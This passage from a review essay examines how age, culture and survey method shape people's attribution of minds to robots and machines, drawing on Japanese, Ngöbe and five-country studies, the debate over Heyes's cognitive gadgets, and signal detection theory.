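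Spatola and colleagues think people in Western countries take "Does this robot have a mind?" to mean roughly "How like a human is it?", whereas East Asians take it to mean "Can it think and have emotions?" Their evidence comes from 313 people from Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States. In Germany and the United States, animism explained about 13 per cent of the variation in how humanlike people considered the robot iCub, but less than 4 per cent of the variation in how much they attributed its behaviour to mental states. In Japan and South Korea, it explained close to zero per cent of the variation in the first measure and about 12 per cent in the second.

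Spatola and colleagues found this pattern by fitting a separate model to each group and comparing the results. A link can be statistically reliable in one group and not in another even if its true strength is the same in both, so the pattern would be more convincing if it appeared again in a larger sample.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking about specific abilities, such as whether a robot would notice that someone had left the room. They could also begin with what people say in their own words. One team developing a questionnaire about humanoid robots collected open-ended answers in Britain and Japan so that its questions would not simply be translated from English.

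### How people use a scale

People with the same opinion can also give different ratings because some avoid the ends of a scale. If this habit is more common in one country, the countries' answers can differ even when their opinions don't. There are some signs of this in Ikari and colleagues' data. Japanese answers were about two-thirds as spread out as American answers on moral care, and about three-quarters as spread out on animism. But they were slightly more spread out on religious belief, so Japanese participants did not avoid the extremes on every topic. The narrower spread on the other two topics may partly reflect greater agreement among Japanese participants.

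The habit of answering near the middle of the scale matters most when both groups have low averages, as they did for robot minds. Suppose Japanese participants had the same opinions as Americans in Castelo and Sarvary's third experiment, but gave answers 30% closer to the middle of the scale. The American averages of 0.71 for soul, 1.38 for consciousness and 2.25 for mind would become 2.00, 2.47 and 3.08. The actual Japanese averages were 2.93, 3.24 and 2.97. A habit of this size would therefore produce more than half of the gap for soul and consciousness, and all of the gap for mind.

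Nobody has shown that the Japanese participants answered in this way, but the calculation shows that the raw averages prove little. The same habit could partly explain the results of Castelo and Sarvary's second experiment, in which Japanese participants put the robots and the human in the same order as Americans did but with smaller differences between them.

An effect that reverses direction between countries is much better evidence, because a habit of choosing answers near the middle of the scale can shrink a difference but cannot reverse it. Describing Pepper as emotional lowered Americans' comfort and raised Japanese participants' comfort, although the rise in Japan was only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). The chatbot study provides a clearer example. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking with a chatbot more than with a stranger, while Americans expected the opposite.

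Researchers could also ask every participant about a person, a dog, a stone and a robot. The Milan researchers did something similar when they asked children about a person and a robot. If Japanese adults rated the minds of a robot and a stone higher than Americans did, and by the same amount, the difference would not be specific to robots. It might reflect animism or a rating habit, and researchers could not tell which by asking about animism on the same scale.

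### Who fills in the questionnaires

Online studies can recruit thousands of people cheaply, but they often use different websites in different countries. In Castelo and Sarvary's third experiment, the Americans came from the research platform Prolific and the Japanese participants from the crowdsourcing site Shufti. Eighty per cent of the Japanese participants were women, compared with 43 per cent of the Americans. The researchers adjusted for age and gender but could not adjust for every difference between the two sites' users.

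Differences in recruitment may explain why two of the larger studies conflict. The chatbot researchers found more general anthropomorphism in Japan than in the United States, whereas Ikari and colleagues, with several times as many participants, found no difference. Ikari and colleagues used the survey company Qualtrics in both countries. The chatbot researchers recruited Japanese and Chinese participants through Qualtrics but Americans through Prolific, so the difference they found between Japan and the United States may partly reflect the recruitment service.

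Inattentive participants are another problem. In the chatbot study, participants had to remember whether the conversation they had read was with a chatbot or a human. About 10 per cent of Americans got this wrong, compared with about 29 per cent of Japanese and 34 per cent of Chinese participants. The researchers left these people out of their main analysis, but including them did not change most of the important results.

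In Ikari and colleagues' study, the American participants seem to have answered less carefully than the Japanese. The researchers removed 222 Americans but only 46 Japanese for problems such as missing answers or entering "11579" as their occupation. Some careless participants probably remained in both groups.

Careless answers might explain why animism was associated with slightly less moral care among Americans. If most attentive people object strongly to cruelty and doubt that a television has feelings, someone who clicks at random will seem unusually tolerant of cruelty and unusually convinced that televisions have feelings. A few dozen such people could create a weak negative correlation between animism and moral care. Ikari and colleagues suggest instead that people in an anthropocentric culture may reject robots that seem too close to humans, but they say this needs further study.

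### What is left of the animism explanation

The evidence that Japanese people are more animistic than Westerners is weak and depends on which questions researchers ask. Ikari and colleagues left out the questions closest to Shinto and found no difference between Japanese and American participants. Spatola and colleagues used two questions of roughly that kind, about spirits living in the sea and in mountains. Japanese and South Korean participants scored slightly higher on these than Germans and Americans, but the difference explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

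So there may be a small difference in beliefs about sea and mountain spirits, and little or none in how people feel about dolls, tools and old clothes. This is the opposite of the pattern that would support the popular argument, because a robot has more in common with a tool than with a mountain.

The higher anthropomorphism that some studies find outside the West is not specific to Japan. *Imagining Others' Minds* describes a study in which adults in China and India scored higher than Americans on a standard anthropomorphism questionnaire. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* reports that Chinese participants anthropomorphised a service robot more than Americans did and saw it as warmer, though not as more competent. Citing earlier research, it attributes the greater anthropomorphism to animism. Shinto has little presence in India or China, so if a tradition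 explains these results, it must be a much broader one, and an explanation that covers more of the world is harder to test.

There is better support for the separate claim that animism, the tendency to see life in objects, matters more to how people judge robots in Japan. In Ikari and colleagues' data, Japanese participants who scored higher on animism tended to show more moral care for robots. American participants did not show this link, and the difference between the countries was very unlikely to be due to chance. Supernatural belief, such as belief in spirits and an afterlife, was also more closely tied to animism in Japan (a correlation of 0.55) than in the United States (0.24).

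How often Japanese participants visited a shrine or temple was only weakly related to their animism and unrelated to their moral care for robots. Three-quarters of them said they were not religious, and only 2 per cent named Shinto as their religion. These results don't rule out an influence from Shinto, since a tradition can influence people who do not practise it. But we would still need some reason to think that the influence comes from Shinto rather than from Astro Boy, government exhibitions or the robot industry.

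Comparisons between countries cannot show why Japanese attitudes toward machines might differ from those elsewhere. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* defines cultural background as national culture, meaning the values, norms and practices of people born and raised in a country. This definition covers all of the possible influences on Japanese attitudes, including Shinto customs and television, so any of them could explain a difference between Japan and the Netherlands or the United States. Comparisons within Japan would be more useful, for example between people who watched the same television but grew up in households that did or did not observe Shinto customs.

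The part of the explanation based on anthropocentrism has somewhat better support, but it accounts for perhaps a seventh of the difference in moral care. Most of that difference has no established explanation.

The national differences in mind attribution also look much smaller than the differences between age groups. On Castelo and Sarvary's question about whether robots have a mind, Japanese and American adults differed by about 7 per cent of the scale. In Reinecke and colleagues' first experiment, American children and American adults differed by 47 per cent of the scale when they rated what a robot can feel. The questions and samples were too different for an exact comparison.

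## Children in different societies

Researchers can find out more about whether people learned their views of machines if they question children of several ages in several societies and compare their answers with those of the adults around them. Comparisons between adults in two countries, or between children and adults in one country, cannot show this on their own.

### Starting alike and growing apart

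Suppose researchers ask people in two towns to rate, from 0 to 3, how much a smart speaker can feel. The averages below are invented.

| Possible result | Age 4 | Age 8 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing apart: first town | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Growing apart: second town | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Constant gap: first town | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Constant gap: second town | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| No gap: both towns | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

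Four-year-olds in two towns might give the same answers about whether machines have minds, while older children answer more and more like the adults around them. If children became sceptical in only one town, maturation alone could not easily explain the difference, because children in both towns matured. Learning would be the likelier explanation.

A constant gap of half a point is less informative. Children might have inherited different tendencies or learned them very early, or the word for "feel" might have a weaker meaning in the second town's language. If there is no gap, maturation would explain the shared decline well, and so would learning, if people in both towns own the same speaker and notice the same failures.

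This design also reduces a problem in comparisons between adults. A poor translation, or a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, should affect every age to a similar degree. Either could produce a constant gap between societies, but is less likely to explain a gap that widens as children get older.

Four-year-olds who say yes to almost every question will give similar answers in any society, so researchers also need to ask about something like a stone to check for this.

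### Five societies

Kara Weisman, whose earlier studies sorted American adults' answers into body, heart and mind, led a team that asked similar questions in five countries. In 2021 the team published answers from 711 adults and 693 children aged six to twelve in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and the South Pacific island country of Vanuatu. According to UMass Amherst, where one of the team's anthropologists works, participants judged things as varied as a rock, a mobile phone, a beetle, a child and a ghost. Sloat reports in *The psychological concept that may change how you process your emotions* that the researchers approached adults in public places such as bus stations and asked for five minutes of their time. They found most of the children through elementary schools.

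As in the earlier studies, the team looked for abilities that people tended to attribute together. In all five countries, adults and children separated bodily sensations from cognitive abilities such as memory and thought.

The societies differed in how they grouped emotions and social abilities. Adults in the United States, Thailand and China treated these as a third group, separate from bodily sensations and cognitive abilities. In Ghana, love and pride fell closer to the cognitive abilities. In Vanuatu, pride went with bodily sensations and happiness with cognitive abilities.

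These differences do not correspond closely to religion. *To Believe Is Not to Think*, from the same project, describes its participants as overwhelmingly Christian in Ghana and Vanuatu, Buddhist in Thailand, and mostly unaffiliated in China. So the two most Christian groups differed from each other, while Thai Buddhists resembled Americans. The team points to more local ideas about the mind, which reflected a need to protect one's private thoughts from malevolent others in Ghana and a need to promote social harmony in Vanuatu.

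Children resembled the adults of their own society most in how they separated mind from body and least in where they placed emotions. The researchers conclude that children may be predisposed to separate thinking from bodily sensation but have to learn the social and moral value of different parts of mental life.

The second half of this conclusion has better support than the first. A six-year-old in any country has had years to notice that a baby can be hungry without remembering much. The study also started too late to show whether children in the five societies begin alike. If the children were spread evenly, each country had about 140 of them, or 20 for each year of age, which is not many for tracing a gradual change.

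Other research suggests that children agree more about emotions than these results imply. When urban and rural indigenous children reasoned about life before birth, both groups tended to treat emotions and desires as the core of a mind. Both findings can be right, since children could agree that emotions are central to a mind without agreeing on which other abilities emotions resemble.

The five-country study offers only limited evidence about machines. Participants judged a phone, but the published findings concern which abilities people group together, not how much of a mind they attribute to the phone. The data are public, so other researchers could compare the answers about the phone by age and country.

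The grouping might still affect how people judge machines. If adults in Ghana think of pride as similar to thinking, someone there who accepts that a chatbot thinks may readily say that it also feels proud. An American who puts pride in a separate group could accept that the chatbot thinks but not that it feels proud. This is only a prediction, because the groups come from answers about many kinds of beings, and people may make an exception for machines.

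### Which things are alive

Hatano and colleagues (1993), in *The Development of Biological Knowledge*, asked kindergartners, second graders and fourth graders in Israel, Japan and the United States whether people, other animals, plants and inanimate objects had each of sixteen attributes, including being alive and feeling pain. The children were young enough to have had little science teaching.

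In all three countries, children treated people, animals, plants and objects as different kinds of thing. But Japanese children were more likely than the others to say that inanimate objects have properties found only in living things. Israeli children were more likely to deny that plants have properties shared by all living things.

The Japanese result is the best evidence from children for a tendency to see life in objects, which researchers have had trouble finding in surveys of Japanese adults. It doesn't show where the tendency comes from, but language may be part of the explanation, since words for "alive" suggest different things in different languages. For example, the Hebrew words for "animal" and "alive" are closely related, so an Israeli child who says a tulip is not alive may partly mean that it is not an animal. The study also predates talking speakers and household robots. In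 addition, a child who thinks a stone is alive doesn't necessarily think it can plan or remember.

Children in different places may also take different routes to an adult view. *Young Children's Personifying and Vitalistic Biology* (Inagaki and Hatano, 1994) reviews the pair's studies of what children understand about living things before they are taught biology at school. "Personifying" means using knowledge of people to make sense of other living things. "Vitalistic" means explaining what the body does by a kind of energy or life force. This idea is widespread in Japan, and Japanese children aged five to eight use it to explain many bodily processes.

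The three-factor theory holds that people begin with what they know about being human, which sounds like personifying. But children may not all begin there. Psychologists compared three groups of children in the United States: urban children, rural children from the majority culture, and rural children from the Menominee, a Native American people. Only the urban children showed an early tendency to use humans as the model for other animals. Even the youngest rural children reasoned from how closely animals are related biologically. The researchers suggest that the urban children relied on humans as a model because they had little experience of nature.

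Children who know animals well may draw on animals as well as people to understand an unfamiliar machine. A farm child might compare a robot dog with a dog, whereas a city child might compare it with a person. Most of the children in studies of robots and smart speakers live in or near cities, so the way they first understand these machines may not be typical of children elsewhere.

### The ocean and the computer

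Adults' views also limit how far Western age trends can apply elsewhere, because children develop towards the views of the adults in their own society. *Grounding principles for inferring agency* (ojalehto, Medin and García G., 2017) compared American university students with adults from the Ngöbe, an indigenous people of Panama. The Ngöbe participants came from a community of about 600 people on a forested Caribbean island, where people live largely by fishing, diving and growing food among the trees.

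In the larger of two experiments, 24 Ngöbe adults and 35 students looked at photographs of fourteen things. For each ability, they ranked the things they thought had it and left out the rest. The table shows how often they included each kind of thing.

| Kind of thing | Memory, communication and morality: Ngöbe | Memory, communication and morality: US | Hunger, pain and fear: Ngöbe | Hunger, pain and fear: US |
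|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 95% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Plants | 59% | 35% | 85% | 43% |
| Sun, ocean and rocks | 36% | 7% | 28% | 1% |
| Robot and computer | 17% | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Tote bag | 6% | 1% | 9% | 0% |

The Ngöbe participants credited plants, the sun and the ocean with more mental abilities than the students did, but credited machines with less memory, communication and morality. So they were not simply more willing to attribute minds to everything, as their low ratings for the tote bag also suggest.

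The Ngöbe participants and the students also differed in what they took as evidence. Many Ngöbe participants accepted a dog's bark as enough proof that it communicates, while students often wanted to know whether the dog intended to send a message. Ngöbe participants tended to rank the kinds of things they considered more alive as more capable of thinking, and only 8 per cent of them said that a robot or a computer is alive. The students' rankings showed no such link. The students had probably also used computers far more, which may have affected their answers.

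The evidence for a difference over machines is weaker than it appears in the table. In the first experiment, with eleven people from each group, Ngöbe participants and students included machines about equally often, although the students ranked them higher. In the second, about half the participants heard questions that mentioned other things, such as whether something can feel hunger *for food or nutrients* rather than just feel hunger. With this wording, the Ngöbe participants included more things overall, the students' answers did not reliably change, and the two groups no longer differed reliably over machines. The wording also raised the Ngöbe participants' ratings of the tote bag, so part of its effect may have been to make them more willing to say yes.

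These results challenge the idea that every child reaches the end of Piaget's stages and believes that only animals are aware. Among the Ngöbe adults, 96 per cent said that the ocean is alive and 88 per cent said that the sun is. A Ngöbe child who calls the ocean alive agrees with her parents and has no mistake to outgrow. If Ngöbe and American four-year-olds started with the same views, the Ngöbe children's belief in a computer's memory would have to fall further than the American children's, while their belief that the ocean is alive might not fall at all. ojalehto and colleagues questioned only adults, so their work cannot show whether this happens.

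Differences among the Ngöbe participants give some support to the idea that these judgments are learned. The researchers looked for shared patterns of answers, using a statistical method that ignored which group each person belonged to, and found two. Of the 35 students, 31 fitted the pattern in which machines ranked above the sun and plants for thinking. Of the 22 Ngöbe participants in this analysis, eight fitted the students' pattern better and 14 fitted the other. These 14 were more likely than the eight to live by fishing and farming and to speak mainly Ngöbere, the local language. They were also more likely to have heard the questions that mentioned other things, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

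*Extraordinary entities* (Weisman, 2022) reviews research on robots and finds that people of all ages readily treat them as planning and remembering, while judgments about their emotions and social abilities seem to vary more with age, culture and history. American children, for example, attribute more emotional and social abilities to robots than American adults do. The Ngöbe results qualify this claim, because the larger difference between the Ngöbe adults and the students was in their judgments about whether machines think. Both groups rated machines so low for hunger, pain and fear that they had little room to differ.

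### Japanese children with robots

In Japan, Okanda, Taniguchi and colleagues questioned three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults before and after they interacted with a robot, in *Preschoolers' and Adults' Animism Tendencies Toward a Humanoid Robot*. They distinguish an "animism error", in which a person attributes both biological and psychological properties to the robot, from "agentic animism", in which a person believes the robot can perceive and think but has no biology.

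The three-year-olds made animism errors, which fits Weisman's conclusion that only very young children are confused about whether robots are living creatures. Agentic animism is close to the view of American four- and five-year-olds who said that a robotic dog can see and feel but has no biological properties. These results don't suggest that Japanese children start from a special view of robots, although the studies used different robots and questions. Whether animism counts as an error also depends on what local adults believe, so "error" would be a poor label for a Ngöbe child's statement that the ocean is alive.

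One finding from Japan contrasts with the decline with age found among American and Italian children. For *Children's Understanding of "Talking" vs. "Action" Robot Dogs* (2007), Fujisaki, Kurata and Asao filmed 53 pairs of five- and six-year-olds playing for five minutes with one of two robot dogs. AIBO moved smoothly and made electronic sounds, while DOG.COM spoke in human words. The six-year-olds talked to the robots more than the five-year-olds did, and more of them described AIBO in mental terms.

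Japanese children may attribute more mental states to robots as they grow up while American children attribute fewer, but the evidence is limited. The Japanese five- and six-year-olds were only a year apart, and the six-year-olds may have mentioned a robot's feelings more often because they were better at talking about feelings. Researchers would need to ask American five- and six-year-olds the same questions about the same two dogs.

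Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural moral judgments and emotions in preschoolers*, showed five-year-olds in Italy and Japan the same videos, in which a child or a robot stole something or refused to share. The videos follow "happy victimizer" stories, named after young children's tendency to say that a wrongdoer feels good about getting what he wanted. The children judged the act, said how the wrongdoer felt, and said how they would feel in its place.

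Because all the children were five, this comparison can show an early difference between the countries but not whether children's views become more like those of the adults around them. Asking children how a robot thief feels also implies that it feels something, unless they can answer "nothing". A child who says that the robot is happy may be explaining how the story works, as she would for a fox in a fable.

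### A study of one machine in many places

There is very little direct evidence on how children in different societies judge machines. Weisman's team questioned children in five countries but did not focus on machines. The Ngöbe study included a robot and a computer but no children. Manzi and colleagues showed robot videos to children in Italy and Japan, but only to children of one age. None of these studies can show whether children in different societies start with similar views of a machine and then diverge as they get older.

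A better study would use one device everywhere, with the same recorded answers translated into each language. An ordinary smart speaker would be a poor choice, because its maker could update it between visits. Researchers would question adults and children aged about four, seven, ten and fifteen. They would ask whether the device, a person, a dog and a stone can each remember a name, get hungry or feel sad, and let people answer "maybe".

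The choice of societies matters as much as their number. Any two countries differ in many ways, so it would help to choose places where adult beliefs vary independently of experience with machines. For example, a study could compare four groups, two in which people see life in many objects and two in which they see little. In each pair, one group would use smart speakers every day and the other would rarely or never use them.

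Parents should answer the same questions separately from their children. If children learn their views at home, their answers should resemble their own parents' answers more than those of other adults in the same town, and the resemblance should increase with age. Shared genes could also produce this resemblance, but they could not easily explain why children in different towns, as groups, moved towards different views.

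Researchers should record what children do as well as what they say. In *Children's animistic beliefs toward a humanoid robot and other objects*, Taniguchi and Okanda (2024) examined what three- and five-year-olds said about a robot and whether they treated it gently, compared with other objects and tools with and without faces. Tracking where children look when a robot turns its head would capture a faster response. If what children said came to differ more between societies while these responses stayed similar, the children might have learned only what to say about machines.

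Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that four-year-olds in two societies give the same average answer and ten-year-olds differ by 0.4 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 200 children of each age in each society, or 800 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the gap is wider at ten than at four. They would need only about 100 ten-year-olds in each society to detect the gap at that age. A smaller study could therefore find a difference between the societies without showing whether it grows with age.

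Nelder and colleagues (2026) showed that large cross-cultural studies are possible by asking children, adolescents and adults in 33 communities whether animals think and feel, and how similar animal thoughts and feelings are to human ones. A similar study of machines would be harder, mainly because machines change so quickly. Researchers would need to return every few years to separate the effects of age from those of birth year, as they would in studies within one country.

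## Whether the variation shows a learned capacity, and whether learning makes it reliable

It is tempting to argue from the findings about age and culture as follows:

1. People of different ages and cultures judge the same machine differently.
2. If a fixed evolved tracker produced these judgments, they would not differ in this way.
3. So people learn the capacity to attribute minds.

People's judgments about machine minds do vary with age and culture, although the evidence is much better for age. American children and adults differ widely over what a robot can feel, whereas the differences between American and Japanese adults are small and change with the question. The inference that the capacity is therefore learned rather than fixed is much weaker. It assumes that a fixed capacity would produce the same judgment from the same cues in everyone, whatever their age or other beliefs. Someone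 who thinks the capacity evolved need not accept that assumption.

### Variation without a learned capacity

Puberty makes adults differ from children without any learning, and a child's surroundings can affect when it begins. Heyes (2019), in *Testing cognitive gadgets*, cites evidence that girls with absent fathers start menstruating earlier than other girls. If the capacity to attribute minds matured in a similar way, seven-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds would judge robots differently even if neither group had learned anything about robots.

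Heyes thinks people learn the capacity, and she answers that puberty is the wrong comparison. A girl's social surroundings can affect the age at which puberty starts, but teaching determines when a child learns to read, how the child reads, and the order in which the parts of the skill develop. If maturation explained the variation and societies differed only in timing, the differences should disappear by adulthood. But Ngöbe adults credit the ocean with more mental abilities than American students do, and some evidence suggests they credit computers with fewer. Maturation may explain part of the decline with age, but it does not explain these differences between adults.

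Adults could also differ because the mechanism they all inherited responds to local conditions. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The psychological foundations of culture*, call the result evoked culture. Similarly, people in sunny places tan more in summer than their relatives in cloudy places, although nobody taught them to tan and they all inherited the same response to sunlight.

Guthrie's reasoning about predators shows how this might work for minds. If missing a predator is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, an animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent. If a miss is only four times as harmful, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. A mechanism that adjusted to local danger would therefore make people see agents more readily in more dangerous places, even if their elders told them the same things as elders elsewhere.

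If local conditions evoke a difference, it should appear in unrelated societies that share those conditions and fade when people move away from them. Among students of East Asian descent, those born in Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot less than those born abroad did. This finding fits evoked culture and learning equally well, because a child who grows up in another country meets different conditions and also hears different things.

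The larger problem is that nobody has identified a local condition that would explain why people differ in attributing minds to machines. Loneliness is a candidate, but it did not predict how comfortable Japanese and American adults were with robots once researchers included other measures. It is even harder to think of a condition that would make people attribute more of a mind to the ocean and less of one to a computer. Besides culture evoked by local conditions, Tooby and Cosmides describe culture that spreads as people reconstruct one another's ideas, so someone who accepts their account of the mind can still say that people learned what they think about computers.

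A third possibility is that people everywhere share an early response and later come to hold different beliefs about it. Sperber and Hirschfeld's *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity* describes such a case, though it does not involve machines. The Vezo of Madagascar publicly hold that a person's ethnicity depends on how they live and not on their birth. But when the anthropologist Rita Astuti gave Vezo adults a problem about a baby raised by parents from another group, the adults reasoned as if birth determined the baby's ethnicity. Vezo children followed the public view when the adoptive parents came from a closely related neighbouring group, but reasoned from birth when the parents came from a more distant one.

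Asking the Vezo only what they believe would miss this, and surveys that ask whether robots have minds could miss something similar. The comparison of Japanese and American university staff hints at this, since the two groups said different things about robots but had much the same fast associations. These cases show that stated beliefs can vary more than the thinking underneath, but not that a shared response is inherited, since two groups can learn the same response.

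Even if researchers found that children in two societies start with the same views of a computer and then diverge, this would show only that children learn which things to attribute minds to. The ability to attribute minds might itself be unlearned, just as children can taste before they learn which berries are bitter.

### The case that people learn to read minds

Heyes argues that people learn this basic ability too. She distinguishes what people think (the "grist" of the mind) from the mechanisms they think with (its "mills"), and she holds that culture supplies many of these mechanisms. Her main example is mindreading, the ability to work out what others think and feel.

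*The cultural evolution of mind reading* (Heyes and Frith, 2014) compares mindreading with reading print. Both depend on dedicated areas of the brain, both vary across cultures around a universal core, and genetically inherited disorders can affect both. Yet people invented writing only five or six thousand years ago, too recently for humans to have evolved a genetic mechanism for reading it. So a skill that each generation has to teach the next can have all these features, which psychologists had often treated as signs that mindreading is innate.

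This comparison removes some of the evidence for an inherited capacity but doesn't show that people learn it. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) summarises the further evidence from her 2018 book. She asks whether children's surroundings contain enough information to account for a skill. If they do, learning may be sufficient, and if not, genes probably supply the rest.

Heyes's best example comes from deaf people in Nicaragua. One group learned Nicaraguan Sign Language when it was new and had very few signs for mental states, and a second group learned it after it had gained more. The first group did worse on a test of understanding that someone can have a false belief, although they were about ten years older. If people learned about minds by examining their own thoughts, or by watching others and testing guesses, the extra ten years should have helped. Heyes concludes that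 conversation about the mind matters more.

Heyes also cites a study of five-year-old twins in which identical twins were no more alike in mindreading than fraternal twins. Since identical twins share more of their genes, this suggests that genes contribute little to the differences between children. Observational studies and training experiments also link children's progress to what adults say to them about mental states. On her account, parents teach without formal lessons, by talking about what people want or have got wrong and by arranging things so that children meet easier mental states before harder ones.

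Heyes thinks babies inherit a preference for faces, voices and the movement of living things, an unusual liking for events that respond to what they do, and a powerful general ability to learn. Starting from a simple interest in faces, they could then learn through reinforcement to follow gaze. In one of her examples, adults who did not usually imitate a robot's movements were briefly trained to make matching movements, and then imitated the robot as much as they imitated a person. Training can therefore quickly extend at least one social response to machines, although copying a robot's hand movements does not mean attributing a mind to the robot.

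### Replies to Heyes

Strickland and Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, point out that many societies have lacked writing, but nobody has found a healthy population that cannot attribute beliefs, intentions and desires. Children in China and Iran tend to learn that someone may lack knowledge before they learn that people can have different beliefs, while children in Australia and the United States tend to learn these in the reverse order. Strickland and Jacob think this shows only that cultures emphasise different aspects of the same ability. In a reply below their article, Heyes agrees that it would take far more than one such study to show otherwise, but says that ethnographic evidence made her doubt that Western ideas about the mind are standard for all humanity. In *Testing cognitive gadgets* she goes further and suggests that some systems for understanding behaviour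 may differ as much as the modern descendants of Chinese and Mesopotamian writing.

Critics also object that Heyes's theory is circular. A pupil learns from a teacher partly by recognising that the teacher means to tell her something, which already requires some mindreading. Heyes answers that a child may need only a rough grasp of what others want and have seen to start learning the rest. This weakens the objection, but Heyes also concedes that the child starts with some understanding of others.

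Sperber, in a comment on the same article, doubts that teaching can fill the remaining gap. To think that Leila believes the cat is on the mat, a child must represent Leila's thought as a thought, and Sperber has never seen an account of how a creature without this ability could learn it. He compares the attempt to teaching an animal that sees in black and white to see colours. Someone may still work out such an account, but Heyes's theory needs one.

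Twin studies support Heyes's argument less than they seem to. In a commentary published with Heyes's précis, the psychologist Marco Del Giudice notes that other twin studies attribute between 15 and 35 per cent of the variation in mindreading to genes. He also argues that such figures are poor evidence of whether a capacity is innate. Genes build human hands, but most differences in the number of fingers come from accidents, so twin studies would make finger number look barely genetic. Interest in and aptitude for chess are about 40 to 50 per cent heritable, yet nobody thinks chess evolved by natural selection. So heritability figures, including the higher ones Del Giudice cites, should not count for or against learning.

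Roige and Carruthers (2019), in *Cognitive instincts versus cognitive gadgets*, object that Heyes's argument depends on a contrast between learned mechanisms and instincts. People may inherit a system specifically for learning about minds. Some songbirds must hear adults sing to learn their song, and populations of the same species sing different dialects, but the young birds inherit a readiness to learn their own species' song. If people are like this, nativists should also expect children to learn about minds from conversation. Heyes replies that a theory deserves more credit for predicting new results than for accommodating old ones. That standard is fair, but it favours her theory only where the two theories make different predictions, and both predict that children who hear more about minds will understand them better.

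Iannetti and Vallortigara (2019), in *Cognitive gadgets and cognitive priors*, draw on the study of animal behaviour to argue that Heyes dismisses instincts too quickly and uses the evidence selectively. Other critics reject the choice between instinct and gadget, because abilities can fall anywhere between developing in much the same way everywhere and depending heavily on local teaching. *Explaining Human Mind-Reading* notes that a purely nativist theory has trouble explaining why mindreading varies across cultures and is not more accurate, and that the cultural theory has the opposite problem.

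Most of this evidence is about people. A child in a false-belief test has to work out what a person thinks, and can take for granted that the person has thoughts. Deciding whether a chatbot has thoughts at all is a different task, and might use different parts of the mind. Even if Heyes is right that children learn to understand false beliefs from conversation, the inherited attention to faces, voices and responsive partners that she accepts may first make a machine seem like someone.

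### What a mechanism evolved to handle, and what triggers it

Whether to trust the capacity depends on whether the cues that trigger a judgment go together with the thing being judged in the place where someone makes it. Knowing whether the capacity is learned or evolved would not be enough to decide this. People learn to read and usually read correctly, but they also learn to tell fortunes from palms. Evolution gave people good depth perception and also left them open to visual illusions.

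Sperber and Hirschfeld distinguish the *proper domain* of an evolved mechanism, which is the range of things it evolved to deal with, from its *actual domain*, which is everything that in fact triggers it. The two rarely match exactly. Many birds that eat insects can recognise wasps, which are dangerous to eat, and avoid them. Hover flies are harmless and nutritious, but birds leave them alone too because they have evolved black and yellow stripes that trigger the same response. Hover flies are therefore in the actual domain of the wasp detector but outside its proper domain.

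People make things that fall within the actual domains of their own mental mechanisms. Masks, portraits and caricatures all trigger the mechanism for recognising faces, and a caricature may trigger it more strongly than an ordinary face because it exaggerates the features that matter. If people have an inherited mechanism for detecting minds, its proper domain would be other people and animals. Its actual domain would also include the furry object that infants followed when it beeped back at them, and a robot dog whose makers wanted it to have a "sense of life".

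Nativists can also answer the argument from variation by pointing out that two societies can share a mechanism but differ in their surroundings. For example, children in one society may grow up with responsive toys while children in the other do not. Sperber and Hirschfeld (2007), in *Culture and modularity*, argue that specialised mechanisms favour both the recurrence of cultural ideas and their variety across societies. But different surroundings cannot explain why people in two societies disagree about the same robot after seeing the same picture. To explain that disagreement, nativists also need differences in belief, in translation or in how people use a rating scale.

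*The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (Arico, Fiala and colleagues, 2011) gives the most specific account of what might trigger a judgment about machines. In its "AGENCY model", fairly simple features, such as eyes, distinctive motion and interactive behaviour, automatically dispose people to attribute conscious states to things that have those features. The researchers tested this by showing people pairings of a thing, such as an insect, plant or artefact, with a property, such as a conscious state, and asking for a quick yes or no. As the model predicts, people attributed conscious states only to things that typically have these features.

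A disposition is weaker than a belief, since someone can feel that a robot is watching her and still deny that it sees anything. People will differ in how readily they overrule the disposition, so the model allows for wide variation in their considered answers. An automatic response can also be learned rather than innate. For example, literate adults had to learn to read, but they cannot help reading a word on a sign.

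In *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged*, Adleberg argues that understanding a system as a mechanism may interfere with the response, because people who understand it this way are unlikely to see it as an agent. Adleberg also argues that many philosophical thought experiments discourage people from attributing consciousness to a system by describing how it works. Adleberg interprets the model as requiring people to see something as an agent before they will think it conscious, but the published model includes only the claim that seeing it as an agent is enough to dispose them to think it conscious.

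If Adleberg is right about mechanisms, an engineer might deny that a robot has feelings because she knows how it works, while a child who sees only its face says that it does. The engineer could still be wrong, since a detailed enough description of nerve cells might have the same effect on how she thought about another person. Knowing how a machine works helps her judge it accurately only if that knowledge bears on whether it has feelings.

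A response to something outside a mechanism's proper domain is not always wrong either. If visitors from another planet had minds, they would be as far outside that domain as any robot, yet a person who attributed minds to them would be right. The mechanism's long success with people and animals would still be poor evidence that she was right, since the visitors might show their feelings in quite different ways, or show the usual signs without having the feelings. Biologists can identify hover flies by other means, so they know that birds make a mistake about them, but they have no such check on whether a machine feels anything.

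### Disagreeing often and judging equally well

One person can say that things have minds more often than another person does without being better or worse at telling which things have them. Signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of yes-or-no judgments, separates the tendency to say yes from the ability to tell the difference. It uses the hit rate *H*, which is how often a judge says yes to things that have minds, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is how often the judge says yes to things that do not.

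The theory converts these rates into measures of sensitivity, *d′*, and threshold, *c*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

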